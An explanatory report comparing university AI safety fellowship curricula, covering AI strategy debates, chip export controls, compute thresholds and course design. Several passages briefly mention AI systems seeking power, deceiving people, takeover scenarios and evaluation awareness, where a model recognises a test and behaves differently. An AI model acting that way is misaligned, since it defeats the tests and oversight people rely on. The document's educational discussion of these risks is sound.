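The older questions about audits and hardware rested on the assumption that the government wanted to regulate frontier AI and needed to know how. By 2026 that was a strange thing to assume about the federal government, which may be why AISST moved towards strategy and towards measures, such as liability, that don't need a new federal regulator. AISST doesn't explain the change. The list is also an advertisement, so participants may well still read about audits.

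The 2026 list is more political and is written from a US perspective. AISST asks how far to prioritise "the free world prevailing" over coordination with China on safety, but includes no comparable question about what a British or Indian government should do. That makes sense for students who want jobs in American policy, but fellows from elsewhere might reasonably want a week on countries without a frontier developer.

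Neither list includes discrimination, deepfakes, surveillance or copyright. Of the listed topics, liability comes closest to covering them, because a court can award damages for a harm of any size. Harvard students who want to work on present harms have other options, including a law clinic on technology and social justice that appears in the Berkman Klein Center's handout.

### Pausing, winning or cooperating

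AISST calls its three strategies "theories of victory", accounts of how the world might get through the arrival of very powerful AI reasonably well. It names the strategies but doesn't define them. Each depends on how soon powerful AI will arrive, how rivals will behave and what inspectors can check, and people who argue about the strategies often disagree about one of these.

Under a pause, developers would stop training models more capable than today's until researchers could show that the next ones would be safe. The case for a pause is strongest if powerful AI is close. If dangerous systems are three years away and reliable safety methods are ten years away, a pause could give researchers the seven extra years they need. If dangerous systems are forty years away, a pause now would delay useful things such as new medicines for very little gain. A pause also requires rivals to stop, or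 to be too far behind to overtake during it.

A pause is easier to verify than most agreements on AI. If all very large training runs are illegal, inspectors only need to find the big data centres and check whether anyone is training a large model there. As algorithms improve, though, the limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would eventually have to look for quite small facilities.

Opponents of a pause usually argue that it would restrain only the developers careful enough to obey it. If the leading American companies stopped and a Chinese or more reckless American company carried on, the same systems would arrive slightly later and in worse hands. Supporters can answer that each country should stop only while the others demonstrably do the same, and that any government has a selfish reason to avoid an AI system it can't control. This is a fair answer, but it makes the pause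 a treaty, which takes far longer to arrange than a decision by a few companies. It also doesn't address what happens when the pause ends. If chip-makers keep improving their products in the meantime, developers could suddenly jump several steps ahead, so a well-designed pause would have to end gradually or cover chips as well.

American dominance means that the United States and its allies build the most powerful systems first and use their position to set the rules. This argument also relies on short timelines, but for a different reason. The American advantage in chips is large now, but over twenty years China could build an equally good industry. Supporters assume that the Chinese government would misuse a decisive lead and wouldn't keep a promise to share one. The strategy needs very little verification, because there is no agreement to verify, but it needs excellent security, because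 a rival could catch up overnight by stealing a finished model.

Winning the AI race may require recklessness. A company with a two-month lead can't spend six months on safety tests without losing that lead. A government that expects to fall permanently behind may also prefer to sabotage a rival's data centres while it still can. In *Our Mission*, AISST says the "AI race" makes responsible development harder to coordinate, so the club seems at least uneasy about trying to win it.

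Defenders of dominance reply that these are arguments for a bigger lead, since a country that is two years ahead can use one of those years for safety work and still stay ahead. That is possible, but the leader would have to slow down just when its models are most profitable and its generals are most interested in them. The lead would also belong mostly to private companies that compete with each other, and a company two years ahead of its Chinese rivals may be only two months ahead of an American one. A law that bound all the American companies would help, but supporters of dominance often oppose such laws because they fear losing speed. Even if everything goes well, a few companies and officials would end up with enormous power over everyone else.

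Cooperative international development would have countries build advanced AI together or under common rules, and share the benefits. One version is a joint laboratory. Another leaves development to national companies but has inspectors check that they follow the same safety standards. Cooperation needs the most time of the three. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs. If powerful AI is five years away, negotiators would have to be much faster. Supporters of cooperation assume that rivals fear an uncontrolled race more than they want to win one.

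It is also the hardest to verify. Because development continues, inspectors have to tell permitted training runs from forbidden ones instead of treating every large run as a violation. Some of the privacy-preserving tools for doing this exist only as research proposals.

A secret project on a dangerous scale needs tens of thousands of chips and a power station's worth of electricity, which are hard to hide from satellites and intelligence agencies. That makes it harder for a country to sign, cheat in secret and win, although a joint laboratory might make cheating easier because its scientists would carry their knowledge home. Inspectors only have to catch a serious violation early enough for the other countries to respond. How early depends on how quickly a cheater could pull ahead, which nobody knows.

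Verification is probably the most useful topic for a cohort's hour. If inspectors could reliably see what happens inside a rival's data centres, both a lasting pause and a cooperative programme would become realistic, and the case for racing would be much weaker. Without that, each government has to guess whether its rival is cheating, and a nervous government will usually assume that it is.

### How well chip export controls work

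The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to send China a chip above certain performance limits. The rules also apply to many chips made outside the United States, because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines or software, and the US government claims authority over chips made with them.

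The policy is possible because a few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government doesn't let it sell them to China. MIT's *Week 7*, a session in a student course, gives this concentration as the reason compute governance is feasible.

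A Chinese developer with fewer good chips can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers. It can still build a powerful model, but more slowly and at greater cost. Restrictions on equipment are meant to stop Chinese factories from making the missing chips themselves.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public system, and many commentators declared that US export controls had failed. DeepSeek reported that it had trained the underlying model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fall just within the 2022 limits and could legally sell it to China until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. R1 is therefore good evidence that the first version of the controls had a loophole, but much weaker evidence about the later version.

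Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In December 2025 DeepSeek said its V3.2 model had gaps in general knowledge because it was trained with less computing power than the leading closed models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%, and complained that serving existing customers used up most of his team's computing power. Companies that want more chips have a reason to say this, although admitting weakness could also put off investors.

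The controls on equipment also seem to have had an effect. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Nvidia sells millions. The official was defending his own department's policy, and the estimate doesn't show how quickly Huawei will improve.

Smuggling weakens all of this by an unknown amount. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Smuggling hardly matters if the true number is near the bottom of that range, but it would be one of China's main sources of computing power if the number is near the top.

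The policy has also changed too often for anyone to measure its effect cleanly. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China under the stricter rules. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing rules to match in January 2026. AISST's spring applications closed on 4 February, so a cohort studying how effective the controls had been would first have had to choose which version to assess.

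Supporters of the H200 decision argue that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American chips if they can buy them, and that a total ban gives Huawei a captive market. Opponents think that computing power is the one thing China is short of and that selling it is foolish. What happened with the H20 slightly favours the opponents. After Washington allowed H20 sales again, the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying the chip, which suggests it had already decided not to depend on Nvidia.

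## Berkeley and Columbia: reusing the Harvard programme, and how much machine learning to teach

The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) runs a policy fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley. In its draft syllabus for autumn 2025, BASIS says that it adopted the curriculum from Harvard's and that its own leaders added to it. The Columbia AI Alignment Club (CAIAC) seems to have borrowed the advertisement of Harvard's AISST, with few changes. CAIAC introduced its spring 2026 policy fellowship with the same four questions, word for word, that AISST had used a year earlier and had since replaced with a longer list. CAIAC also reused AISST's sentence on the subjects that past fellows studied.

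The organisers had chances to swap material in person. CAIAC's *News* (2025) mentions a workshop that the Harvard and MIT groups organised in April 2025, and a social later that month that Columbia students attended. Harvard's outline has probably reached Brown too. The student AI safety team there, BAIST (2025), gave three of its sessions almost the same titles as AISST's first three weeks.

Copying a programme saves organisers the work of choosing and timing extracts. Someone at Harvard had already chosen 12 minutes of reading for beginners from a long paper on catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks and colleagues: page 2, pages 6 and 7, and the bottom of page 8 to page 11. Berkeley's organisers could reuse that selection. They may not have been short of money, since Good Ventures, a foundation that funds Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a $227,000 grant to support BASIS. But student organisers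 have their own classes, and choosing extracts well takes days.

However, a copied syllabus doesn't change when the original does. AISST revised its syllabus for summer 2025, but Berkeley's autumn draft follows the older version, including its timings. Berkeley's draft and Harvard's summer draft both assign the 2024 interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which the expert panel replaced with a full report in January 2025. A 2017 explanation of neural networks is still fine, but readings on what the best models can do, or on what the law requires, need checking every term.

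The old questions on Columbia's page are less outdated. One of them, how regulators can audit frontier systems, is still worth asking. But an applicant in 2026 couldn't tell from the page whether the fellowship would discuss export controls, liability or competition with China.

Borrowed wording also makes it harder to know who attends. CAIAC says its past fellows came from public policy, law, political science and technical fields, but that sentence is Harvard's, so it is weak evidence about Columbia. CAIAC says in its own words that fellows have mostly been Columbia undergraduates, master's students and other graduate students. Campus security keeps outsiders away during term, while the summer session is remote and open to other students and to professionals. Columbia University's *Job Opportunity* (2025), which advertised the eight-week reading group despite its title, invited students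 from Columbia and neighbouring Barnard College.

### A graduate survey at Columbia

Barkett, who led one of CAIAC's two policy sections in a semester when the club also had two technical ones, says each facilitator tailored the curriculum to their own strengths. Barkett's section worked like a graduate survey course, with fellows reading across the field and using the readings to come up with research ideas.

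Fellows could outline an empirical paper or a conceptual one. An empirical outline had a research question of one or two sentences, two or three paragraphs on methods, a prediction, and a few sentences on why the study would be interesting or important. For example, a fellow who had read about AI companies' safety reports might propose giving 20 civil servants the same report and asking each whether the model was safe to release. The fellow might predict that they would disagree. Writing the prediction down first helps because almost any result can look obvious afterwards.

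For a conceptual paper, fellows had to extend the week's readings by combining ideas from two papers into a more general theory, criticising one and proposing an alternative, or developing a rival theory. They then underlined the sentence or two that stated their thesis. This is harder than joining a discussion, where a student can get by with a few sensible remarks, because a paper outline needs a claim. It must also take longer. According to CAIAC's page, the fellowship requires no work beyond the meetings, and it is hard to see how a cohort could read, discuss and design a study in two hours.

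Barkett wanted the section to prepare people for competitive research fellowships such as MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, and eventually for jobs at companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Barkett says several of the club's alumni have gone on to work at research organisations and programmes, including Redwood Research and MATS. None of the six places Barkett names is a government body. The format probably suits future researchers better than people who want to work for a senator, since writing a two-page memo would be more useful to the latter. The further reading is unusually international, though, with AI strategies from 18 countries and the African Union.

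CAIAC's interest in research extends beyond that section. It describes its members as a community of technical and policy researchers, and in November 2025 it held a student roundtable on getting into governance research. For summer 2026, CAIAC (2026) advertised a paper club in Lower Manhattan on technical safety research rather than policy.

### Berkeley's opening weeks

| Week | Reading | Minutes | In Harvard's older draft? |
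|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lin and colleagues, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* | Not given | No |
| 0 | Berger, *What is AI Safety and Security?* | Not given | No |
| 1 | 3Blue1Brown, *But what is a neural network?* (part) | 12.5 | Yes |
| 1 | Buchanan, *The AI Triad* | 21 | Yes |
| 1 | Ngo, *Visualizing the deep learning revolution* | 15 | Yes |
| 1 | Henshall, four charts on AI progress | 8 | Yes |
| 2 | Hendrycks and colleagues, summary and misuse | 12 | Yes |
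| 2 | Chan and colleagues, *Harms from increasingly agentic algorithmic systems* | 10 | Yes |
| 2 | Hendrycks and colleagues, power-seeking and deception | 10 | Yes |
| 2 | Ngo and colleagues, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* | Not given | No |
| 2 | *International Scientific Report* | Not given | No |

BASIS requires no reading for Week 0, so the two articles listed are presumably for keen participants. Roughly, AI safety is about harm that AI systems cause without anyone intending it, and AI security is about people who attack or misuse those systems. The distinction became topical in 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

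Week 1 takes about 57 minutes. The video explains how a small network uses 13,002 adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an image of a handwritten digit into a guess at which digit it is. Buchanan's paper describes the ingredients of an AI system and why they matter to governments. Ngo's history shows how fast deep learning improved at tasks such as generating images, and Henshall's charts support the view that progress will continue. Ngo's and Henshall's pieces are mainly about the speed of progress, which leaves only about half an hour for how machine learning works.

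BlueDot's 2023 course set aside 100 minutes for its introduction to machine learning. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* lists the same video, the same paper by Buchanan and the same history by Ngo, so Harvard may well have found them there. BlueDot also assigned Ngo's short introduction to machine learning, an explanation of how ChatGPT works, and a second video, on how gradient descent trains a network. Berkeley's list leaves out the second video, and the one it includes is mostly about what a network is, so participants depend on Buchanan's paper to learn how training works.

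Harvard has cut its primer further. In the summer 2025 draft, AISST allowed five minutes for Buchanan's summary and 20 for the new reading on scaling, which leaves under 18 minutes on how the technology works.

Berkeley's second week has 32 minutes of timed reading. The extracts from Hendrycks and colleagues cover deliberate misuse, including engineered pandemics, and AI systems that seek power or deceive people. Up to this point the week matches Harvard's, but Berkeley replaced a 20-minute essay by Ajeya Cotra, written for general readers, with an academic paper by Ngo and colleagues on much the same problem. The newer paper is more rigorous, but it discusses reinforcement learning at some length, which Week 1 does not appear to cover, judging by its titles. Berkeley lists the *International Scientific Report* without the page numbers given in Harvard's summer draft. Unless the facilitator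 picks some pages, few participants will read much of it.

### The AI triad

Policy students need a few facts about training in almost every later week, but they don't need to be able to train a network. Developers choose a model's design, and a training process then repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's answers. Because nobody writes the behaviour line by line, nobody can look up the rule that makes a model refuse a dangerous request, and regulators have to rely on tests. Training a frontier model is also a huge single project, while running one more copy is cheap, so regulators have far fewer events to supervise under a rule that applies before training than under a rule about use.

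In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Buchanan summarises the technology in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The triad is computing power, algorithms and data. For GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, the data was about 540 gigabytes of text, which engineers filtered from almost a trillion words. The algorithm had around 175 billion parameters and learned to predict the next word. The computing power came from a set of powerful computers that ran for days.

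The three components are very different to regulate. An algorithm can fit in a paper, and once it is published, nobody can withdraw it. Data is bulkier, but anyone can copy it, and much of it is on the open internet. Two companies can use the same dataset at once, but they can't both use the same chip at full capacity.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute a good target for governance. Large training runs are detectable, chips are excludable because they are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, and a few companies control several steps of the supply chain. Compute is also quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure what each can do.

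Besides export controls and reporting rules, governments could keep an international register of advanced chips, or subsidise computing time for researchers who can't afford it. More drastically, chip-makers could limit how many chips can work together, which would physically cap the size of a training run. Sastry and colleagues don't endorse all of these, and say they disagree among themselves about which are desirable.

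A primer should cover compute governance and its limits in the same meeting. Algorithms keep improving, and a specialised model, such as one for biology, may need little computing power and still be dangerous. Monitoring can expose personal or commercial secrets, and whoever controls the chips gains a lot of power over everyone else. Sastry and colleagues suggest leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing the controls regularly.

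Buchanan was early to this idea. In Foreign Affairs' *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, he argued that policymakers paid attention to data and algorithms but treated compute as a boring commodity. He later joined the Biden White House, and in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he said that events had borne out his view of compute, which he couldn't prove in 2021. He isn't a neutral judge of his own prediction, but the export controls show that the American government came to agree with him. Students who read the 2020 paper can miss how unusual its argument was, since it is now close to conventional wisdom.

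### Estimating a model's training compute

Because compute is quantifiable, lawmakers can write a number into a statute, and a student can estimate which side of it a model falls on:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For every token the model reads in training, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter.

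Multiplying 400 billion parameters by 15 trillion training tokens gives 6 × 10^24, and six times that is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had about this many parameters and training tokens.

The formula is also useful for checking loose language. CSET's paper describes GPT-3's training as quadrillions of calculations. For 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, the formula gives an estimate of 3.15 × 10^23, or about 315 million quadrillion. The paper's wording isn't exactly false, but a student who relied on it for the scale would be off by a factor of around a hundred million.

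The example model is above the European Union's threshold. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, but can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

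The same model is below California's threshold. The state's frontier AI law, as passed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, nearly three times the example's total. A model of the same size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold.

The European threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany want to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who worries about catastrophic risk, also support revising it. The European Commission included a review of the threshold in its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers'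 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed many duties for high-risk systems. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The threshold therefore appears to have still been 10^25 in September 2026, but the Commission can change it without a new law, so a facilitator should check it before each term. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, the example model would fall below both thresholds.

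The EU also uses a lower threshold to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts it at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, images or video. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include an annex on training compute, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one of the Commission's reference models, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. The Commission puts that model's training compute at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula.

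The simple version of the formula fails for models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, as many recent ones do. DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula should count only the active parameters, which gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10^25, well above it, so a student who didn't know this would put V3 in the wrong legal category.

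The estimate also leaves out most of the computation done after the first round of training. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed, and the 15 trillion tokens don't account for any of this. California's law counts this later training, and the EU counts cumulative compute, so the legally relevant figure can be much higher than 3.6 × 10^25. Another company may also modify the finished model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says that, as a guide, the modifier takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 1.2 × 10^25 in this example.

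Even an exact count of training compute wouldn't measure how dangerous a model is. Two models trained with the same compute can have very different abilities if one had better data or a better algorithm, and a model can often solve harder problems if it computes for longer before answering. A compute threshold is best used to decide which models deserve a closer look. Outsiders usually have to guess at the inputs to the count, because many companies no longer publish the size of their models.

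### How long the primer should be

The main argument for a short primer is that a second meeting on machine learning would displace a topic such as liability or export controls. Many disputes in AI policy also don't depend on technical detail. For example, whether a court should hold a developer responsible for a customer's crime is mostly a question about law and incentives. Government officials can regulate aircraft without knowing how to design them because they can ask engineers.

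Supporters of a short primer can also quote Buchanan, who claims that his 13-word sentence captures everything policymakers need to know. A short primer might help recruitment too, because two opening weeks of neural networks could persuade a law student that the fellowship is for programmers. No club seems to have published dropout figures that would test this.

But Buchanan follows his 13 words with a whole paper, and his reasons for doing so support a longer primer. He warns that policymakers who don't understand AI will be a passive audience for the people who build it and will fail to notice what it can't yet do. Asking an engineer works only if the official can tell a good answer from a self-serving one, and many of the engineers who know frontier models best work for the companies that a law would regulate. The aircraft comparison is also imperfect, because aviation regulators have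 decades of agreed tests and AI regulators don't.

The DeepSeek example also supports the longer primer. Someone who has learned only that FLOP measures computing power can repeat the threshold but can't apply it. An organiser at George Washington University has reported technical gaps too.

A policy fellow who wants more could in principle take the technical fellowship as well. CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship* invites people to do both, but it asks for the same grounding in machine learning as Harvard's, which a politics student won't get from half an hour of explanation. CAIAC recommends introductory material to fill the gap, but the student would have to work through it alone.

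The case for more technical teaching is stronger, but the teaching need not all come in week one. Students are more likely to remember what a FLOP is if they need it that evening to decide whether a law applies to a model. An organiser could keep Berkeley's first hour, swap Henshall's charts for part of the gradient descent video, and spend 20 minutes on the compute estimate in the week on chips. Reinforcement learning could come just before the readings on deception. This takes more planning and a facilitator who can explain the material, so it may be beyond a club that has just copied its syllabus.

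Columbia's policy school has a longer alternative, a semester-long course on AI for policymakers. In *AI A Survey for Policymakers*, Parikh (2025), who taught the course in spring 2025, recommended CAIAC's reading group to students because the group covered many topics the class wouldn't focus on. The two seem to complement each other, but few CAIAC fellows can take both. The spring 2026 catalogue entry, Columbia University's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists 25 places, open to students of the policy school.

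## Oxford, Cambridge and MIT: policy taught inside a shared course

At Harvard and Columbia, a student who wants to study both the technical and the policy side has to do two fellowships. Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT have put both into a single course. MIT's group teaches everyone the same eight-week curriculum, Oxford's split its students up halfway through, and Cambridge's let them choose from a range of workshops.

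### Oxford: three weeks together, three apart

The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) began in summer 2024, when the safety and governance team of OxAI, an older student society, decided to become independent. On OAISI's *About* page, the organisers call AI safety "a sociotechnical issue" and say they support both governance and technical work.

That autumn OAISI ran a six-week reading group, the *Strategy Fellowship*, on questions that come before any particular law or research project. Participants discussed how soon very capable AI might arrive, what the leading companies plan to do, how an AI system could take over, and whether slowing down is plausible. Some topics were fairly specialised, such as "biological anchors", a way of forecasting AI progress from estimates of how much computation the human brain does. OAISI wanted both near-beginners and people already working in the field,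 which must have made it hard to pitch the discussions at the right level.

In early 2025 OAISI provisionally replaced this with a fellowship that had similar aims but divided the fellows after three weeks. Everyone spent the first half on strategy and the risks of advanced AI. In the second half, fellows joined a technical or a governance cohort, depending on their background and interests, and studied the most promising ways to reduce those risks. Cohorts had five to eight members, met for two hours a week and did all their reading in the session.

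OAISI paid facilitators by the hour and let them sign up for three weeks or all six. Facilitators arranged the meeting times, printed the readings, brought snacks and answered questions on Slack. The three-week option was sensible because someone who can lead a good discussion of takeover scenarios may know nothing about export rules.

Participants in the first half weren't guaranteed a place in the second. OAISI didn't publish how it chose, but organisers who have met someone three times know much more than they could learn from an application form. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, a student group in Atlanta, calls its own selection noisy and believes it missed several great applicants in autumn 2025. The drawback of selecting at the halfway point is that anyone OAISI turned away had spent six hours on why advanced AI might be catastrophic and hardly any time on what to do about it.

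The split fellowship may have run only once. By June 2025, OAISI listed it as a past activity. Its current activities were a Monday dinner for technical researchers, Thursday project evenings in the computer science department, and a reading group on AI control (ways of using an AI system safely even if it is working against its developers).

The group's bootcamp has lasted better. ARBOx is a full-time, two-week technical course, and OAISI scheduled its fourth round for June and July 2026. *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) also announced a "generalist" stream for people without a technical background, with writing sprints, forecasting and tabletop exercises. Even this stream's list of likely topics didn't include law or regulation. The organisers had warned that the stream would depend on the applicants, and they later dropped it without saying why. OAISI's *About Us*, on the group's newer website,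 says that some of the group's programmes assume no technical knowledge, but it refers people to BlueDot for a structured introduction.

### Cambridge: a range of workshops

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) ran its six-week *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* in the same term as Oxford's split fellowship. The programme was open to civil servants and students of public policy or international studies, as well as software engineers and science students. It took three to five hours a week, including preparation, assignments and social events. All the workshops were in Cambridge, but CAISH said it would consider paying travel costs for Londoners who couldn't otherwise come, which probably helped it recruit civil servants.

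Everyone began the programme with one to three workshops on the basic ideas and the reasons to care about them. Participants then chose from workshops and lectures, some requiring Python programming and others about policy, and had to attend at least four to complete the programme. CAISH's sample questions included whether sanctions on the chip industry would calm or worsen a race between the major powers, and how formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended, could make AI safer.

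Like Oxford, Cambridge filtered participants between the stages, but it told them the criteria. They had to attend the introductory workshops and complete the assignments satisfactorily, and CAISH warned that not everyone would continue.

Applicants named a preferred track on the form for CAISH's *AI Safety Fast Track*, but CAISH used the answers mainly to decide which workshops to run later. This is looser than Oxford's split, because a civil servant could attend three policy workshops and one on reverse-engineering neural networks without changing cohort. However, speakers couldn't assume the audience had been to any other workshop in the second stage, so it would have been hard to build an argument over several weeks. If most applicants preferred the technical track, those interested in policy may also have had few policy workshops to choose from. CAISH doesn't appear to have published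 the numbers for each track.

### MIT: one week in eight

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) gives policy the smallest share of the three. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the curriculum for the summer, starts with a self-paced introduction to machine learning. After that come eight weekly topics:

1. trends and timelines
2. outer alignment, or how developers specify the wrong goal
3. inner alignment, or how a system learns a different goal from the one specified
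4. threat models, including bioterrorism and cyberwarfare
5. control and oversight
6. interpretability and evaluations
7. governance and liability
8. research and careers

At two hours a week, governance gets two of the 16 hours. MAIA also gave it one week in spring 2026, so the summer round wasn't an exception.

By the end of the week, fellows should be able to explain why existing tort law handles AI badly, describe how compute governance works, and assess American export controls on chips. Tort law lets people who have been harmed sue for compensation. A negligence rule requires them to show that the developer was careless, which is difficult when there is no agreed standard for training a frontier model carefully. Strict liability makes the developer pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. That is easier for victims and gives companies a reason to look for precautions that courts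 wouldn't think to require, but it could also discourage them from releasing useful products. Neither rule works well for a disaster so large that the company can't pay.

MIT's list for the week has five core readings and 28 optional ones. MAIA assigns no work between meetings, so a section that spends an hour reading has about 12 minutes for each core text. The optional readings cover the EU's AI Act, China's AI policy, state laws, international institutions and companies' own safety policies, and could fill a separate policy fellowship.

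MAIA sends students who want a policy fellowship to Harvard. The "Policy Fellowship" listed on MAIA's *Get Involved* page is AISST's, and the entry advertises it with AISST's old list of questions. This makes the small amount of policy in MIT's course easier to defend, because interested students can get eight more weeks of it nearby.

In autumn 2026, sections of about ten fellows meet in MAIA's office with two facilitators, both MAIA members with experience in AI safety research. The course is open to anyone and requires no background, but MAIA gives preference to MIT students and especially encourages people with machine-learning experience to apply. MAIA expects membership applicants to have taken this course or to have equivalent experience, such as safety research, so a law student who took only Harvard's fellowship might not qualify.

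### A crisis simulation at Georgia Tech

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative has tried mixing people of different backgrounds for a single afternoon. Its *Spring AI Safety Forum* (2025), a three-hour public event in March, began with a short keynote for everyone, followed by a choice between a technical workshop and one on forecasting and legislation. A month later, the group ran a half-day crisis simulation for faculty, designed with the university's Model UN club.

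The players represented governments, companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation*, the organisers sent them many invented press releases and intelligence reports about rapid AI development, a possible biological attack, cyberattacks and rising international tension. The players had to debate and coordinate their policy responses in real time.

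In the game, a preliminary World Health Organization report described AI-enabled pathogens spreading across Central Asia. The player representing China closed the borders and brought back pandemic-era lockdowns, which caused confusion and economic instability elsewhere. As tension over Taiwan grew, the player representing OpenAI pushed for military contracts with the line "A free Taiwan is a fee Taiwan." The afternoon ended with a discussion of how the profit motive might distort access to information and speed up an arms race.

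Parv Mahajan, who directed the simulation, said he could never have predicted China's move and thought it revealed a lot about how unprepared countries might react. That seems too generous, because one academic playing China for an afternoon is poor evidence about the Chinese government, and the real China kept its borders largely closed for almost three years during the COVID-19 pandemic. The simulation more plausibly benefits the players, who have to act on incomplete information and then deal with the consequences of other players' decisions.

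It is unknown whether they learned anything, as the organisers reported no survey or test, and Mahajan created the university's news page about the event himself. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Yixiong and Parv, describes what appears to be the same exercise. It was adapted from a tabletop game by AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and Yixiong and Parv had edited it for people with little technical background. They write that it was one of the few things that attracted senior faculty, "even if they thought the game conditions were ridiculous", and that they hoped to take it to public policy groups next.

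### What a law student and a computer scientist learn

The table assumes that a student who can choose a track chooses the familiar one.

| Programme | Law student | Computer scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, early 2025 | 3 weeks on strategy and risk, 3 on governance | 3 weeks on strategy and risk, 3 technical |
| Cambridge, early 2025 | 1–3 introductory workshops, then at least 4, mostly on policy | 1–3 introductory workshops, then at least 4, mostly technical |
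| MIT, 2026 | 1 week on governance, 2 on trends and threats, 4 technical, 1 on careers | The same |
| Harvard, separate fellowships | 8 weeks on policy, with a short technical primer | 8 technical weeks, no policy |

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that lets a company release a model once it passes a safety test. A law student from Harvard's policy fellowship should be able to discuss which agency would enforce the bill and how it would affect competition with China. A law student from MIT's course would have less to say about that, but would see the bill as much weaker because they had learned about evaluation awareness, the problem that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

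The computer scientist from Harvard's technical fellowship would probably spot the problem with the test too, but might never have considered who pays if the model passes and then causes harm. A shared course teaches engineers about regulation only if the shared part covers it. At MIT, that student would have spent part of an evening on this question. Oxford's computer scientist might not have, because the shared weeks covered strategy and risk, and the governance weeks came after the split.

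Sorting students by background also gives them more of what they already know. A law student will have time to learn about negligence in law school, but may never get another chance to have someone explain how a model learns the wrong goal. This is an argument for MIT's approach, and for Oxford placing its lawyers in the technical cohort. But AI policy is only partly law, and law students who want to work on it also need to learn how chip export controls work and what a compute threshold measures. Law schools don't usually teach these subjects, and two hours isn't enough to cover them.

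### The case for each design

Shared courses are easier for a small club to run because they need only one syllabus, one set of facilitators, and enough applicants to fill one cohort. First-year students can also wait to choose between technical and policy work until they know what each involves. AI Safety USC, at the University of Southern California, designed its shared course for people with backgrounds ranging from mathematics and neuroscience to law. The course aims to give them the vocabulary to talk about risks from AI, time to form their own views, and resources for going further. These goals are modest enough for a mixed group to meet in a few weeks.

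A mixed group is much harder to teach in depth. In MIT's week on interpretability, fellows read about linear probes, simple tests for whether a network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information. A machine-learning student may find this easy, while a law student may spend the reading hour working out what "internal activity" means. The machine-learning student could struggle in the same way during the liability week, and the facilitators' research experience probably makes them better at helping law students with interpretability than at helping engineers with liability.

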